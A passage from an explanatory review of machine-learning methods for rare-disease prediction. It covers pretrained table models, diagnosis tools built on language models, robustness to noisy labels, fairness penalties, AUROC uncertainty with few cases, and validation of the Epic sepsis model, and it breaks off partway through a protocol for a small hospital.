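*PhenoBench* (Sapir, Diament and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods, none of them a TabPFN variant developed by its own team. Each method predicted 52 numerical outcomes, such as blood sugar, in a research cohort of more than 13,000 people with detailed measurements. Across 160 comparisons, TabPFN 3.5, the newest version, had the best average rank. XGBoost came last, behind even ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights.

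The gaps behind the rankings were small. Six pretrained table models, including two versions of TabPFN, explained on average about one percentage point more of the variation in the outcomes than ridge regression. Sapir and colleagues also gave the tree methods only limited tuning. They cite another 2026 study, by Shaktah and colleagues, in which TabPFN had only limited gains over well-tuned older methods on twelve yes-or-no clinical predictions.

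TabPFN is therefore most useful with about a thousand patients or fewer and a modest number of variables. Above about 10,000 patients, older methods are likely to do at least as well. Nearly all the clinical evidence comes from datasets with far more patients than a rare disease could provide, so how TabPFN would perform with five cases and five controls is still unknown.

PhenoBench also tested Chronos-2, a general pretrained model of time series. Sapir and colleagues ran glucose and sleep recordings through it and fitted ridge regression to its output. Ordinary summary features from the same recordings gave better predictions in 25 of 31 glucose comparisons and 30 of 32 sleep comparisons. The gap narrowed with more training patients. In one of the worst failures, the model's output had 3,076 numbers per person, and there were only 691 people to learn from.

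### What the medical literature can supply

When a disease has sixty known patients, no hospital has enough records to train a model well. But doctors have often published descriptions of the disease, and researchers have tried several ways of using those descriptions in place of cases.

SHEPHERD, by Emily Alsentzer and colleagues, uses a graph that links symptoms, genes and diseases. Because real cases are so few, the team trained it mainly on simulated patients, created by drawing symptoms associated with a disease, leaving some out and adding unrelated ones. The network learns to place a patient close to the gene responsible for their disease, much as a prototypical network places a patient close to a class average. The team tested it on 465 real patients with 299 diseases, from an American programme for people other doctors could not diagnose, and it ranked the correct gene first for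 40% of them.

DeepRare, which a team in Shanghai described in a 2025 preprint, uses a language model to search medical databases and the web, then produce a ranked list of possible diseases with reasons. Given only symptoms, it ranked the correct disease first in 57% of cases on average across its test collections. In 109 cases that also had genetic data, it did so in 77, compared with 58 for Exomiser, a standard program for finding disease-causing genes.

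The strongest evidence so far comes from patients whom specialists had tried and failed to diagnose. According to OpenAI (2026), researchers from the company, Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard gave a language model, o3 Deep Research, the clinical and genetic data of 376 such patients. Doctors reviewed the explanations it suggested, ordered further tests and confirmed a diagnosis in 18 cases (4.8%). *NEJM AI* published the study in June 2026.

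ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) mentions the 18 patients but not the other 358. It also reports that the model took six to ten minutes per case and that a certified laboratory confirmed every diagnosis before the families were told. One patient, a 28-year-old woman, had waited nearly two decades for a diagnosis of a muscle disease with about 60 published cases.

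A yield of 4.8% is useful in cases that experts had given up on. It is unclear how much of that yield is due to the model, because geneticists keep discovering new disease genes, and experts reviewing the cases again without the model would have solved some of them.

A Canadian project works on an earlier stage, finding patients who never reach a specialist. JMIR describes ThinkRare, an algorithm at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario that picks out children who may need genetic testing. It has led to 21 new diagnoses, with a success rate of 70%, which implies that about 30 children have been followed up.

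Language models are weaker at producing numbers. Sapir and colleagues gave 14 of them a person's age, sex, weight measure, glucose data and blood results and asked them to predict other measurements. The models beat ridge regression in 8 of 304 comparisons. The comparison favoured the regression, which had learned from other people in the cohort, while the language models had seen none of them. Every model gave the width of the arteries in the retina on roughly the micrometre scale that doctors use, but the dataset recorded it in pixels. A few labelled examples would probably have revealed the scale, which is one reason local cases still matter.

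### Records, privacy and remembered answers

Assembling the records to train these models is far harder than finding the computing power. The Stanford record model took about four days to train on one graphics processor, and one of the EveryQuery models took a little over two hours. But each of the strongest record models learned from more than a million patients, which few hospitals can match, and Wornow and colleagues could publish records for less than 1% of the patients in their source data.

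Language models don't have to be pretrained on private records, but they take longer to run. Hegselmann's language model took almost 22 hours to process the Stanford test collection, while the record model took six minutes. A hospital that uses a language model run by an outside company also has to send that company patient data.

A model trained on private records may reveal something about the people in them. Pang and colleagues ran four kinds of attack on 3.7 million artificial patients generated by CEHR-XGPT, including one that tried to work out whether a given person was in the training data. All four risk scores were below the accepted threshold. But the scores measure risk across the whole dataset, so a generated record could still copy the history of a hospital's only patient with a certain disease.

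Large models can also score well because they have memorized the answers to a test. Public collections of rare-disease cases draw heavily on published reports, which may have been in a language model's training data, and a model that searches the web may find the report itself. This may have inflated DeepRare's scores. TabPFN was trained on synthetic tables, which contain no real patients, but TabDPT was trained on real datasets, which might include a popular public table later used to test it. The Stanford record model avoids this problem because Wornow and colleagues kept the test patients out of its training data. The Boston study avoids it too, because no one had already worked out the answers.

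## Can meta-learning correct for missing, wrong or biased data?

Meta-learning can correct for some defects in data, but only if it also has something the defective data lack, such as trustworthy labels or source tasks in which the defect varies. Ordinary few-shot methods usually have neither. Rafiei and colleagues cite incomplete, noisy and biased health data as a general reason to use meta-learning, but that reason does not apply to these methods. Researchers have built other methods to handle wrong labels, unequal treatment of groups and hospitals missing from the training data.

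### Wrong labels in a small support set

If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, a support set of ten contains at least one error 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Prototypical networks assign a patient to the class with the nearer average, or prototype, so label errors can shift the boundary between classes. If a share e of the controls are undiagnosed cases, and the network places them near the other cases, the control prototype moves a fraction e of the way towards the case prototype. The boundary lies halfway between the two, so it moves towards the cases by e/2 of the original distance between the prototypes.

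For example, suppose the two classes follow bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart. With correct labels, the boundary correctly classifies 84% of cases. If 20% of the controls are undiagnosed cases, the boundary moves by a tenth of the distance between the centres and correctly classifies only 79% of cases.

The size of e depends on where the controls come from. If a disease affects 1 person in 2,000 and a quarter of cases are undiagnosed, a random sample of controls would contain about one hidden case per 8,000 people. Controls from a specialist clinic, who have similar symptoms and may be waiting for a diagnosis, could include many more.

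False diagnoses move the boundary the other way. If a share f of the labelled cases do not have the disease, the boundary moves by a net (e − f)/2 of the distance. The two kinds of error nearly cancel when each class has a thousand patients and 10% of the labels in each are wrong. At the same error rate with five patients in each class, they fail to cancel in 54% of support sets, which moves the boundary by at least a tenth of the distance.

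Liang and colleagues measured how much wrong labels reduce accuracy in classifying everyday photographs, using tasks with five classes and five labelled images per class. They swapped some labels at random and recorded the percentage of new images classified correctly.

| Wrong labels per class, out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks, wrong images removed | 68.2 | 66.1 | 62.6 | 56.9 |
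| Prototypical networks | 68.3 | 62.4 | 51.4 | 38.3 |
| MAML | 63.3 | 53.3 | 42.6 | 31.0 |
| TraNFS | 68.5 | 65.1 | 56.7 | 42.6 |

The top row separates the effect of bad data from that of having little data. Two wrong labels lowered the score of prototypical networks by 17 points. About 6 of those points come from having only three useful images, and the other 11 come from the wrong images. MAML's score fell even more, so training on episodes did not make either method robust.

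### Learning to spot the odd example

TraNFS, in the bottom row, is Liang and colleagues' own method. It uses a transformer to compare the support examples with each other and gives less weight to those that look unlike the rest of their class. When two in five images were wrong, it recovered about half of the performance lost. Replacing the average with a median, a much simpler remedy, recovered almost none.

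Liang and colleagues trained the transformer to handle wrong labels by swapping labels in the training episodes, varying how many they swapped, and telling the network which ones were wrong. Without these swaps in training, accuracy with two wrong labels was 52.9% instead of 56.7%. The method assumes that the original training labels and all the query labels are correct, so a hospital would need source diseases with confirmed diagnoses to use it.

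Errors were harder to handle when the two wrong images in each class came from the same other class. Accuracy then fell to 47.8% for prototypical networks and 54.0% for TraNFS. Diagnostic errors often follow this pattern, because doctors tend to mistake a rare disease for one particular common one. A method that discounts outliers could also discount correct labels when a disease takes several forms, for example if four support patients have the kidney form and one has the skin form.

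Standard methods for handling wrong labels do not solve the problem in few-shot learning. *RNNP*, a 2020 paper on robust few-shot learning, tested two of them, JoCoR and Co-Teaching+, on small support sets. Both train a pair of networks, and both did poorly because they had too little data.

### Checking many doubtful labels against a few good ones

Some hospitals have the opposite problem, with thousands of doubtful labels and a small number that experts have checked. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, use the checked labels to decide how much each doubtful one should count. At every training step, their algorithm works out how each patient would change the model, and asks whether that change would also reduce the loss on the checked patients. In symbols, the weight of patient i is proportional to

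max(0, ∇L_checked · ∇L_i)

where each ∇L is the gradient of the loss for the patients named. Suppose a model has two weights, and moving them in the direction (2, 1) would reduce the checked loss fastest. Three patients pull the model in the directions (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding them gives 3, 1 and −2. The negative value becomes zero, so the patients count for 75%, 25% and nothing.

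This is meta-learning in a different sense from learning a new disease from five cases, because there is only one task. The checked set serves as the query set.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on about 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. In the test closest to medicine, they moved 40% of the labels into a single "background" class, much as undiagnosed patients end up among the controls. An ordinary network reached 59.5% accuracy. Reweighting with 100 correctly labelled images raised this to 86.7%, but ordinary training, stopped early and then fine-tuned on the same 100 images, reached 85.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from having clean labels rather than from reweighting. On a harder collection with 100 classes and 1,000 clean images, reweighting led by more, with 59.3% against 55.2%.

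They also tried random errors spread over all the classes. Random weights for each image, with no clean data, gave 86.1% accuracy on the ten-class photographs, and reweighting with 1,000 clean images gave 86.9%. Almost any method that stops a network memorising random errors is enough to handle them.

*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) uses the clean data to learn a general rule for weighting examples instead of a separate weight for each one. A small network takes an example's current loss as input and outputs its weight. When 40% of labels were wrong, the network learned to give less weight to examples with a high loss, because a mismatch between the model's prediction and the label suggested a labelling error. When the labels were right but some classes were rare, it learned to give those examples more weight, because a high loss usually meant an unfamiliar example of a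 rare class.

Medical data can include both wrongly coded patients and unusual true cases, and the loss alone cannot distinguish them. The rule has to learn the difference from the clean set. If no patient in the clean set has the skin form of a disease, the rule may discount every patient who does.

Artificial errors also make the gains look larger than they are in practice. With random errors in 40% of the labels, Meta-Weight-Net raised accuracy on the ten-class photographs from 68.1% to 89.3%. The gain was smaller on a million clothing pictures labelled from sellers' descriptions, where accuracy rose from 68.9% to 73.7% using 7,000 checked images. Labels taken from radiologists' reports are more like the sellers' labels than like random swaps. Shu and colleagues give no score for an ordinary network fine-tuned on the 7,000 checked images, so some of the 4.8 points may come from the extra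 clean data.

Reweighting can also become less protective against wrong labels as training continues. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, analyse it mathematically for very wide networks. The signal that changes a patient's weight is that patient's error multiplied by the errors on the clean set, with similar clean patients counting more. Early in training, this signal pushes the weights of wrong labels to zero. Once the model fits the clean set, its errors there are close to zero, and so is the signal. Small inaccuracies then dominate, and wrong labels can regain some weight.

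Their replacement compares patients by the network's internal features, which remain informative after its errors on the clean images vanish. It needs 2,000 clean images and reached 74.2% on the clothing pictures. They note that researchers do not yet fully understand how bias in the clean set affects the result.

Reweighting is of little use for most rare diseases, because a hospital has so few coded patients that staff can check every file. It suits large collections, such as 100,000 X-rays labelled by software, of which radiologists can check a thousand.

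### When every task has the same bias

Suppose a city and the villages around it each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease, but doctors have diagnosed 90 of the city's cases and only 50 of the villages'. In a support set drawn from the diagnosed cases, 64% will come from the city on average, rather than 50%. The query set has the same skew, so evaluating on it cannot reveal the problem.

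A model that gave all 2,000 patients their true average risk of 10% would have a total log loss of about 518. One that gave city patients 9% and villagers 5% would have a lower loss, about 501. Training will therefore favor the biased predictions if the model can identify villagers, for example by their addresses or how rarely they see a doctor.

If doctors underdiagnose villagers to the same degree for all 160 source diseases, the model will learn that pattern and start from it when learning a new disease. Five cases of the new disease, about three of them from the city, will not contradict it. More source tasks make the model more certain of the pattern, just as more readings from a faulty blood pressure cuff make the wrong average more precise.

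Meta-learning could help correct this bias if some of the source data came from a programme that had screened everyone. Researchers could adapt the model on ordinary records and score it on the screened patients, so that predicting too low a risk for villagers would raise the loss. Variation between tasks is not enough without this step, because if the query labels in each task have the same bias as the support labels, the model will learn to reproduce whatever bias it detects. Ren and colleagues make a similar point about training on flawed data in general, writing that correcting the bias "is inherently ill-defined" without a definition of an unbiased test set.

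### Adding a penalty for unfairness

Slack, Friedler and Givental (2019), in *Fairness Warnings and Fair-MAML*, add a fairness penalty to both of MAML's updates, so that the model learns a starting point from which it can become accurate and fair with few examples. The loss for each task becomes

L + γR

where R is the penalty and γ sets its strength. One version of R is 1 minus the average probability of a favourable prediction in the disadvantaged group. For a scarce nursing programme, a favourable prediction would be selection for extra care. This version pushes the group's selection rate up without looking at the labels. Another version counts only members of the group whose recorded label is favourable.

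Fair-MAML was tested on American crime statistics, with each state as a task. The model predicted whether a community's violent crime rate was in the top half for its state. It trained on 25 states and adapted to each of five others using ten communities. Fair-MAML balanced accuracy and fairness better than an ordinary pretrained network given the same fairness penalty and the same ten communities. This is the right baseline, although five test states are few. LAFTR, a method that first learns a fair representation of the data, needed at least 30 communities to give reasonable results. *Fair Meta-Learning For Few-Shot Classification* (2020) also changes MAML, controlling how closely the model's decisions track group membership in every task.

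In the example of the city and the villages, the penalty that ignores the labels would help by raising the villagers' scores. But this works only because the disease really is equally common in both places, which the researchers would have to know from another source. If the disease were truly rarer in the villages, the same penalty would produce false alarms.

The version that uses recorded labels would not reveal the problem, because it would count the 50 diagnosed villagers as cases and the 50 undiagnosed ones as healthy. A model that found 80% of the recorded cases in both places would look fair, even if it missed most of the undiagnosed villagers.

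A support set of five cases drawn from these records has an 11% chance of including no villagers, which would leave the label-based penalty without the data it needs during adaptation. Both versions also need the records to show who belongs to which group.

A model that is fair in one place may not be fair in another. Slack and colleagues trained a network with the label-free penalty to predict whether defendants in Florida would be arrested again. They then made 2,000 copies of the data, shifting the averages of variables such as age and number of previous offences, and the network failed their fairness test on 800. Some of the shifts were large, but patients at two hospitals can also differ a great deal.

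### Preparing for a hospital that has sent no data

Few-shot learning uses labelled patients from a new hospital. Domain generalisation, a related field, tries to build a model that works there with none. *Advances and Challenges in Meta-Learning* (2023), a technical review, describes MLDG, which imitates the move to a new place during training. Researchers with data from several hospitals split them in each round, for example into hospitals A and B. The algorithm takes a step that reduces the loss on A and checks whether the same step also helps on B. It minimises

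L_A(θ) + βL_B(θ − α∇L_A(θ))

where θ stands for the model's weights, α is the step size and β sets how much B counts. For small steps, this favours weights at which the gradients of the two hospitals point the same way. *Domain Generalization for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) lists uses of meta-learning of this general kind on CT scans of the spine and on slides of breast tissue, both from several sites.

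This should discourage shortcuts that work at only one hospital. If a marker on hospital A's X-rays happens to correlate with pneumonia but doesn't at hospital B, a training step that relies on it will not reduce B's loss. But the method cannot remove a shortcut that works at every hospital, such as detecting a collapsed lung from the chest tube used to treat it.

A rare disease may have cases from only one hospital, so the data can't be split by hospital. Tian and Gao (2021), in *Improving the Generalization of Meta-learning on Unseen Domains via Adversarial Shift*, generate imitation tasks from a single source. A layer in the network stretches and shifts the internal features of each image, learning to make the task as hard as possible without moving the images too far from the originals. The model then trains on both the altered and the real tasks. Tian and Gao report better results on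 benchmarks that test few-shot learning on unfamiliar kinds of data. Because the altered images keep their original labels, the method can imitate a different scanner but not a hospital that defines sepsis differently.

### Stroke prediction in Britain and Finland

A study of stroke shows how patterns shared across tasks can mislead a model on real records. In *Bayesian Meta-Learning for Improving Generalizability of Health Prediction Models*, Wharrie, Eick and colleagues (2023) predicted later disease from the diagnoses, prescriptions, ages and sexes recorded up to 2011 for 223,756 UK Biobank participants. Their 25 tasks included six types of stroke. The meta-learned model estimated a range of plausible weights from all the tasks and then adapted it to each one. They also adapted the models to predict stroke in FinnGen, a Finnish database of 472,845 people.

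The table gives AUROCs for three of the stroke types and for Finland.

| | Ischaemic stroke | Bleeding around the brain (subdural or epidural) | Subarachnoid haemorrhage | Any stroke, Finland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each type | 0.694 | 0.720 | 0.601 | – |
| Plain meta-learning | 0.724 | 0.707 | 0.561 | 0.738 |
| Similar tasks, by simple associations | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.555 | 0.750 |
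| Similar tasks, by genetic evidence | 0.724 | 0.730 | 0.616 | 0.764 |

Plain meta-learning beat the separate models on four of the six types. It did worse on subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding in the space around the brain, often from a burst artery. The meta-learned models relied on much the same information for every type, including age and male sex. But in these data subarachnoid haemorrhage was more common in women (0.22%) than in men (0.13%). The separate model learned this, while the meta-learned one still predicted stroke more confidently for men.

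The labels in this example were correct. The model carried over a pattern that was true of most strokes, as it would carry over a recording bias found in most diseases.

Wharrie and colleagues reduced the harm by making each task learn mainly from similar ones. For subarachnoid haemorrhage, it helped to judge similarity by genetic evidence, but not by which facts in the records went with each disease. The genetic evidence came from Mendelian randomisation, which uses inherited gene variants to estimate whether something such as high blood pressure causes a disease. People's genes do not depend on how often they see a doctor, so the method adds information that recording habits have not shaped, although it needs assumptions of its own. The resulting score of 0.616 was only slightly above the separate model's 0.601, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

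The Finnish results are weaker evidence of how the models would perform at unseen hospitals, because Wharrie and colleagues fine-tuned them on Finnish patients before testing. They also report no AUROC for a model trained only on Finnish records. With almost 50,000 stroke patients in the database, such a model might have done as well.

### Missing tests

Reweighting and fairness penalties change how much a patient counts or how a model scores a group, but they do not restore missing values. Meta-learning that treats each hospital as a task could in principle help a model interpret these gaps. For example, some hospitals may measure lactate only in patients doctors are worried about, while others measure it in everyone on admission. A missing result is a good sign at the first kind of hospital but probably means a lost sample at the second. A model trained on both kinds could learn to check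 which it was dealing with.

Ten labelled patients would be too few to show reliably how often a hospital runs a test. If it tests one patient in ten, a random group of ten has a 35% chance of including nobody with a result. Counting the results in all of the hospital's records would answer the question without labels or meta-learning.

Gaps that depend on the missing value itself are harder to correct. If every laboratory leaves out half of its negative tumour tests, a mutation will look too common everywhere, and adding more hospitals will not reveal the error. One laboratory that recorded every result for similar patients would be enough to reveal it.

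## How can one tell whether a model trained on few cases works?

A rare condition leaves few patients for testing a model as well as few for training it. The Stanford test set has 1,255 people for celiac disease, an immune reaction to gluten that damages the gut, and only 13 of them have a new diagnosis. If a model scored an AUROC of 0.75 on this group, a different 13 patients would have given a different score. A standard formula estimates how much the score would vary from one group of patients to another.

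### Thirteen cases

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, derived the standard error of an AUROC, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. For m cases and n people without the disease, it is the square root of

[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ mn

Here A is the AUROC, Q₁ is the probability that two random cases both score above one random non-case, and Q₂ is the probability that one random case scores above two random non-cases. Hanley and McNeil approximate these as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

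With A = 0.75, Q₁ is 0.6 and Q₂ is 0.643. For 13 cases and 1,242 others, the three terms in the brackets are about 0.2, 0.5 and 99.7. Dividing their sum by 13 × 1,242 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.079. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 0.60 to 0.90, so the model could be barely useful or very good. The interval is 0.30 wide, while most gains in this field are between 0.01 and 0.15.

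Adding people without the disease would hardly help. With a million of them, the standard error would still be 0.079, because every comparison would involve one of the same 13 cases. With 130 cases, it would fall to 0.025.

The celiac task has 21 positive labels from those 13 people because some patients have more than one prediction date. Treating the labels as 21 separate patients would give a standard error of 0.062, which is too small. Researchers can avoid this by resampling whole patients when they estimate uncertainty.

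Comparing two models takes even more cases. By Hanley and McNeil's calculations, a study needs 565 cases and 565 non-cases per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in AUROC from 0.75 to 0.80. Detecting a rise from 0.75 to 0.85 takes 136 of each. These numbers assume that each model is tested on different patients. Testing both on the same patients takes fewer cases, because an unusually difficult patient lowers both AUROCs. On the celiac task, if the two AUROCs had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.05, so a gain would have to be about 0.10 to be distinguishable from chance.

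The best of several scores is also likely to be too high by chance. If a team tries ten models that all have a true AUROC of 0.75 and reports the highest score on the celiac patients, that score will average about 0.84, even if the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

### When a quarter of the test patients are cases

Researchers often evaluate models on groups with a much higher share of cases than a clinic would see, as Li and colleagues did with ProMeta, where about a quarter of the people had the disease. This makes sense when cases are scarce, and it leaves the AUROC unchanged on average, but it can make a test look much more useful than it is. The table shows the results of screening 200,000 people with a test that finds 80% of cases and correctly clears 90% of everyone else.

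| Share with the condition | Cases flagged | Others flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 40,000 | 15,000 | 73% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,600 | 19,800 | 7.5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 80 | 19,990 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.6 | 20,000 | 0.008% |

The test is equally accurate in every row. A flag multiplies the odds of disease by 8 (80% divided by 10%), so odds of 1 to 3 become 8 to 3, but odds of 1 to 1,999 become only 8 to 1,999.

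If a condition affects 1 in 2,000 people, a test that finds 80% of cases must wrongly flag no more than about 0.36% of unaffected people to reach a PPV of 10%. A small control group cannot show that a model is this accurate. A model that raises no false alarms among 100 controls could still have a true false-alarm rate of 3%, which would mean a PPV of about 1.3%. To rule out a rate above 0.36%, researchers would need about 830 controls with no false alarms. Controls are usually plentiful, so there is rarely a good reason to test on only 100.

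Training on as many cases as controls also inflates the predicted risks, which the AUROC does not show. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) notes that standard benchmarks for health records mainly test how well models rank patients. It warns that models that predict from similar past patients may find only a small, mixed group for someone with a rare condition and then give a confident but wrong risk estimate.

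Calibration is hard to check with few cases. If a model predicts 13 cases in a group and 13 occur, the agreement looks perfect, but the true expected number could be anywhere from about 7 to 22. Researchers can still detect large errors, such as predicting 300 cases where 13 occurred.

### Labels that the shot count leaves out

A method described as learning from five cases may have used ten, because some researchers, including Wornow and colleagues, use an equal number of additional cases to choose the model's settings. This is a fair way to compare models, but a hospital with only five cases in total could not do the same without training on fewer than five.

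The shot count can also exceed the number of different patients. At 64 shots, the celiac task has only 62 positive training labels, from 48 people, so Wornow and colleagues' procedure repeats some labels. The validation set, which they use to choose settings, has 11 positive labels from eight people.

Five cases and five controls are too few to choose a model's settings reliably. At that sample size, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.16, so choosing among settings whose AUROCs differ by 0.02 is almost random. It is usually better to choose the settings using data from other diseases and train on all five cases.

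The result also depends on which five cases the model gets. Suppose a method's AUROC averages 0.75 over all possible support sets, with a standard deviation of 0.06. An experiment with 600 support sets would estimate that average to within about 0.005. But a hospital has only one support set, and about one hospital in six would get a model below 0.69. Studies should therefore report the spread between support sets, or the 10th-percentile score, along with the average.

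### A stronger baseline can reverse the result

Overlap between training and test diseases can make a method look better than it is. This may have happened with ProMeta, whose rules allowed related diseases in both sets. A weak baseline has a similar effect and is easier to overlook, because its name may not show how well the researchers set it up.

Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, rebuilt twelve models from the past decade and tested them under the same conditions. In earlier comparisons, researchers often took more care with their own model than with its rivals, so Pollet and McDermott assigned one AI coding agent to each model, with the same instructions and checks. They tested the models on hospital records from Boston (MIMIC-IV) and Northwestern (NWICU), using ten clinical prediction tasks in each, such as predicting kidney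 injury within 48 hours.

Three of the twelve models used boosted trees, and the best two of these had very different inputs. One used a short list of measurements chosen for their clinical relevance, as researchers have typically done when using trees as a baseline. The other used summaries of every code in the records over many periods, which came to nearly six million columns in the Boston data. The table gives the average AUROC on the ten clinical predictions at each hospital, and the score of the best pretrained network.

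| | Boston | Northwestern |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, short list | 0.805 | 0.759 |
| Best pretrained network | 0.833 | 0.797 |
| Boosted trees, millions of columns | 0.860 | 0.818 |

Anyone who tested only the first kind of trees would have concluded that pretrained networks were better. The second kind outperformed the networks by about as much as the first kind had trailed them. However, on another set of tasks in the Boston data, the wide version took about 28 hours of computing per prediction, compared with 11 seconds for the short list and two hours for the network.

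Pollet and McDermott trained every model on all the available data, so their results do not show that trees with millions of columns would perform best with only five cases. The earlier few-shot tests on Stanford records suggest that they would not. The models Pollet and McDermott tested are reconstructions that may differ from the originals, and each was trained only once per task.

They also set a minimum number of test cases, which few studies of rare conditions do. They required at least 40 test examples of the less common outcome for clinical predictions and at least 150 for a second set of tasks, which involved predicting whether a randomly chosen code would appear in a patient's record within a randomly chosen time. The celiac task has too few test examples to meet either minimum.

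Pollet and McDermott ranked the models on these random tasks and again on the clinical ones, and in Boston the two rankings agreed on 91% of pairs of models. Agreement between the different kinds of task and the two hospitals ranged from 76% to 92%. Single tasks were less reliable. In about one comparison in six, a clinical task favoured the model that was worse on average. A hospital choosing a method for a rare disease would therefore do better to rely on many well-measured tasks than on 13 patients with that disease. How far this holds with only a few training cases is still untested.

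Comparing published scores is harder still. *The Taxonomies, Training, and Applications of Event Stream Modelling* (2026) found that studies of the same prediction report different measures, including AUROC, AUPRC and F1, and often use private data. It concludes that readers often cannot tell whether a model did better because of its design, the data preparation or the choice of measure.

### The Epic sepsis model

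Most diagnostic models for rare diseases have not been tested at another hospital. *Machine Learning, Large Language Models, and Multimodal AI*, a review of 81 studies of rare diseases in children, found that 76 reported internal validation, but only 21 tested a model on outside data and only 12 collected any data prospectively, as new patients arrived.

A model for a common condition shows what can go wrong without such tests. Epic Systems, which makes record software for many American hospitals, released a sepsis warning model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a University of Michigan study, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. At the threshold studied, the model flagged 18% of all patients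 but missed 67% of those with sepsis. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

The model added little to what doctors already knew. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics promptly.

The low score had a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.64, and with so many cases, chance cannot explain it. Part of the disagreement came from the labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise and not the definition that matters to patients. Results also varied widely at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs in external tests from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

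Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses boosted trees, and hospitals can refit it to their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had refitted it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. This time the results supported Epic's own estimate of 0.83 to 0.86.

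The new model is clearly better, but it still produces many false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site to find 60% of the sepsis cases, the PPV was between 13% and 26%. A hospital in Cleveland had the highest AUROC but a PPV of 20%, while one in Oregon with an AUROC of 0.85 had a PPV of 26%. Sepsis was more common at the Oregon hospital, where 6.4% of patients had it after exclusions, compared with 1.8% in Cleveland. The threshold score ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients or raise far more alarms.

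The 60% figure leaves out some patients with sepsis. Following Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues excluded people who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. If they count as missed, the model detected 42% to 54% of all cases.

A model's measured performance also depends on how researchers count its predictions. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and the main analysis counted a patient as found if any score before the onset of sepsis passed the threshold. When Wong and colleagues instead judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the PPV fell to between 2% and 4%. A doctor would have to check between 24 and 69 alerts to find one such patient. Hospitals can reduce this burden by silencing repeat alerts for several hours. Studies should state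 which kind of count they report.

### What the guides and the rules ask

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is one of the two main guides that journals and reviewers have for judging such studies. It is a 27-item checklist of what a study of a prediction model should report. Under it, researchers should justify the number of patients and explain any method they used to balance cases and non-cases, including how they corrected the predicted risks afterwards. Test data must not include anyone whose data the researchers used to train the model or choose its settings, and should represent the people on whom doctors will use the model. Collins and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model", since a good result in one place does not guarantee one elsewhere.

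A study can follow the checklist perfectly and still be poor, because the checklist covers only reporting. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides a tool for judging quality, with 16 questions on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they tested it. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that used the tool, the questions cover whether the patients are representative, whether there are enough of them, how the researchers handled missing data and whether information leaked from the test data into training. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, another review that used it, rated the testing part of a study at high risk of bias if the answer to a question about testing was "no" or "probably no". Few studies of rare diseases would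 do well on sample size, however careful the researchers were.

Regulators ask for similar things in more general terms. In 2021, the American, Canadian and British regulators published ten principles, which include using data from patients who represent the intended population and keeping test data independent of training data. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need outside certification, to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Neither text sets a minimum number of cases. As passed in 2024, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to allow a delay until August 2028, so the date may have changed.

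### A protocol for a small hospital

Suppose a hospital group with 500,000 patients has 18 confirmed cases of a rare disease and wants a model that suggests whose files a specialist should read. It could proceed as follows.

1. **Write the plan before looking at any results.** The team decides who the model will score, how many files the specialist can read in a month and what PPV would make the reading worthwhile. If the specialist can read 50 files a month and the team wants at least one true case in every 50, the PPV has to be 2% or more. A specialist confirms all 18 cases from the full files, and the team draws several thousand controls from the same clinics where it will use the model.

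2. **Choose the method on other diseases.** The team picks 30 or so commoner diseases, each with at least 150 cases set aside for testing, and pretends to have only 17 training cases of each. It compares every candidate method, including a simple model that uses only age and sex, a regression on code counts and a classifier on a pretrained model. Each method gets the same labels, and the team repeats the comparison with many random draws of the 17 cases. It then picks the method with the best average, after checking how badly that method does on its worst draws, and fixes all its settings. This uses up none of the 18 real cases.

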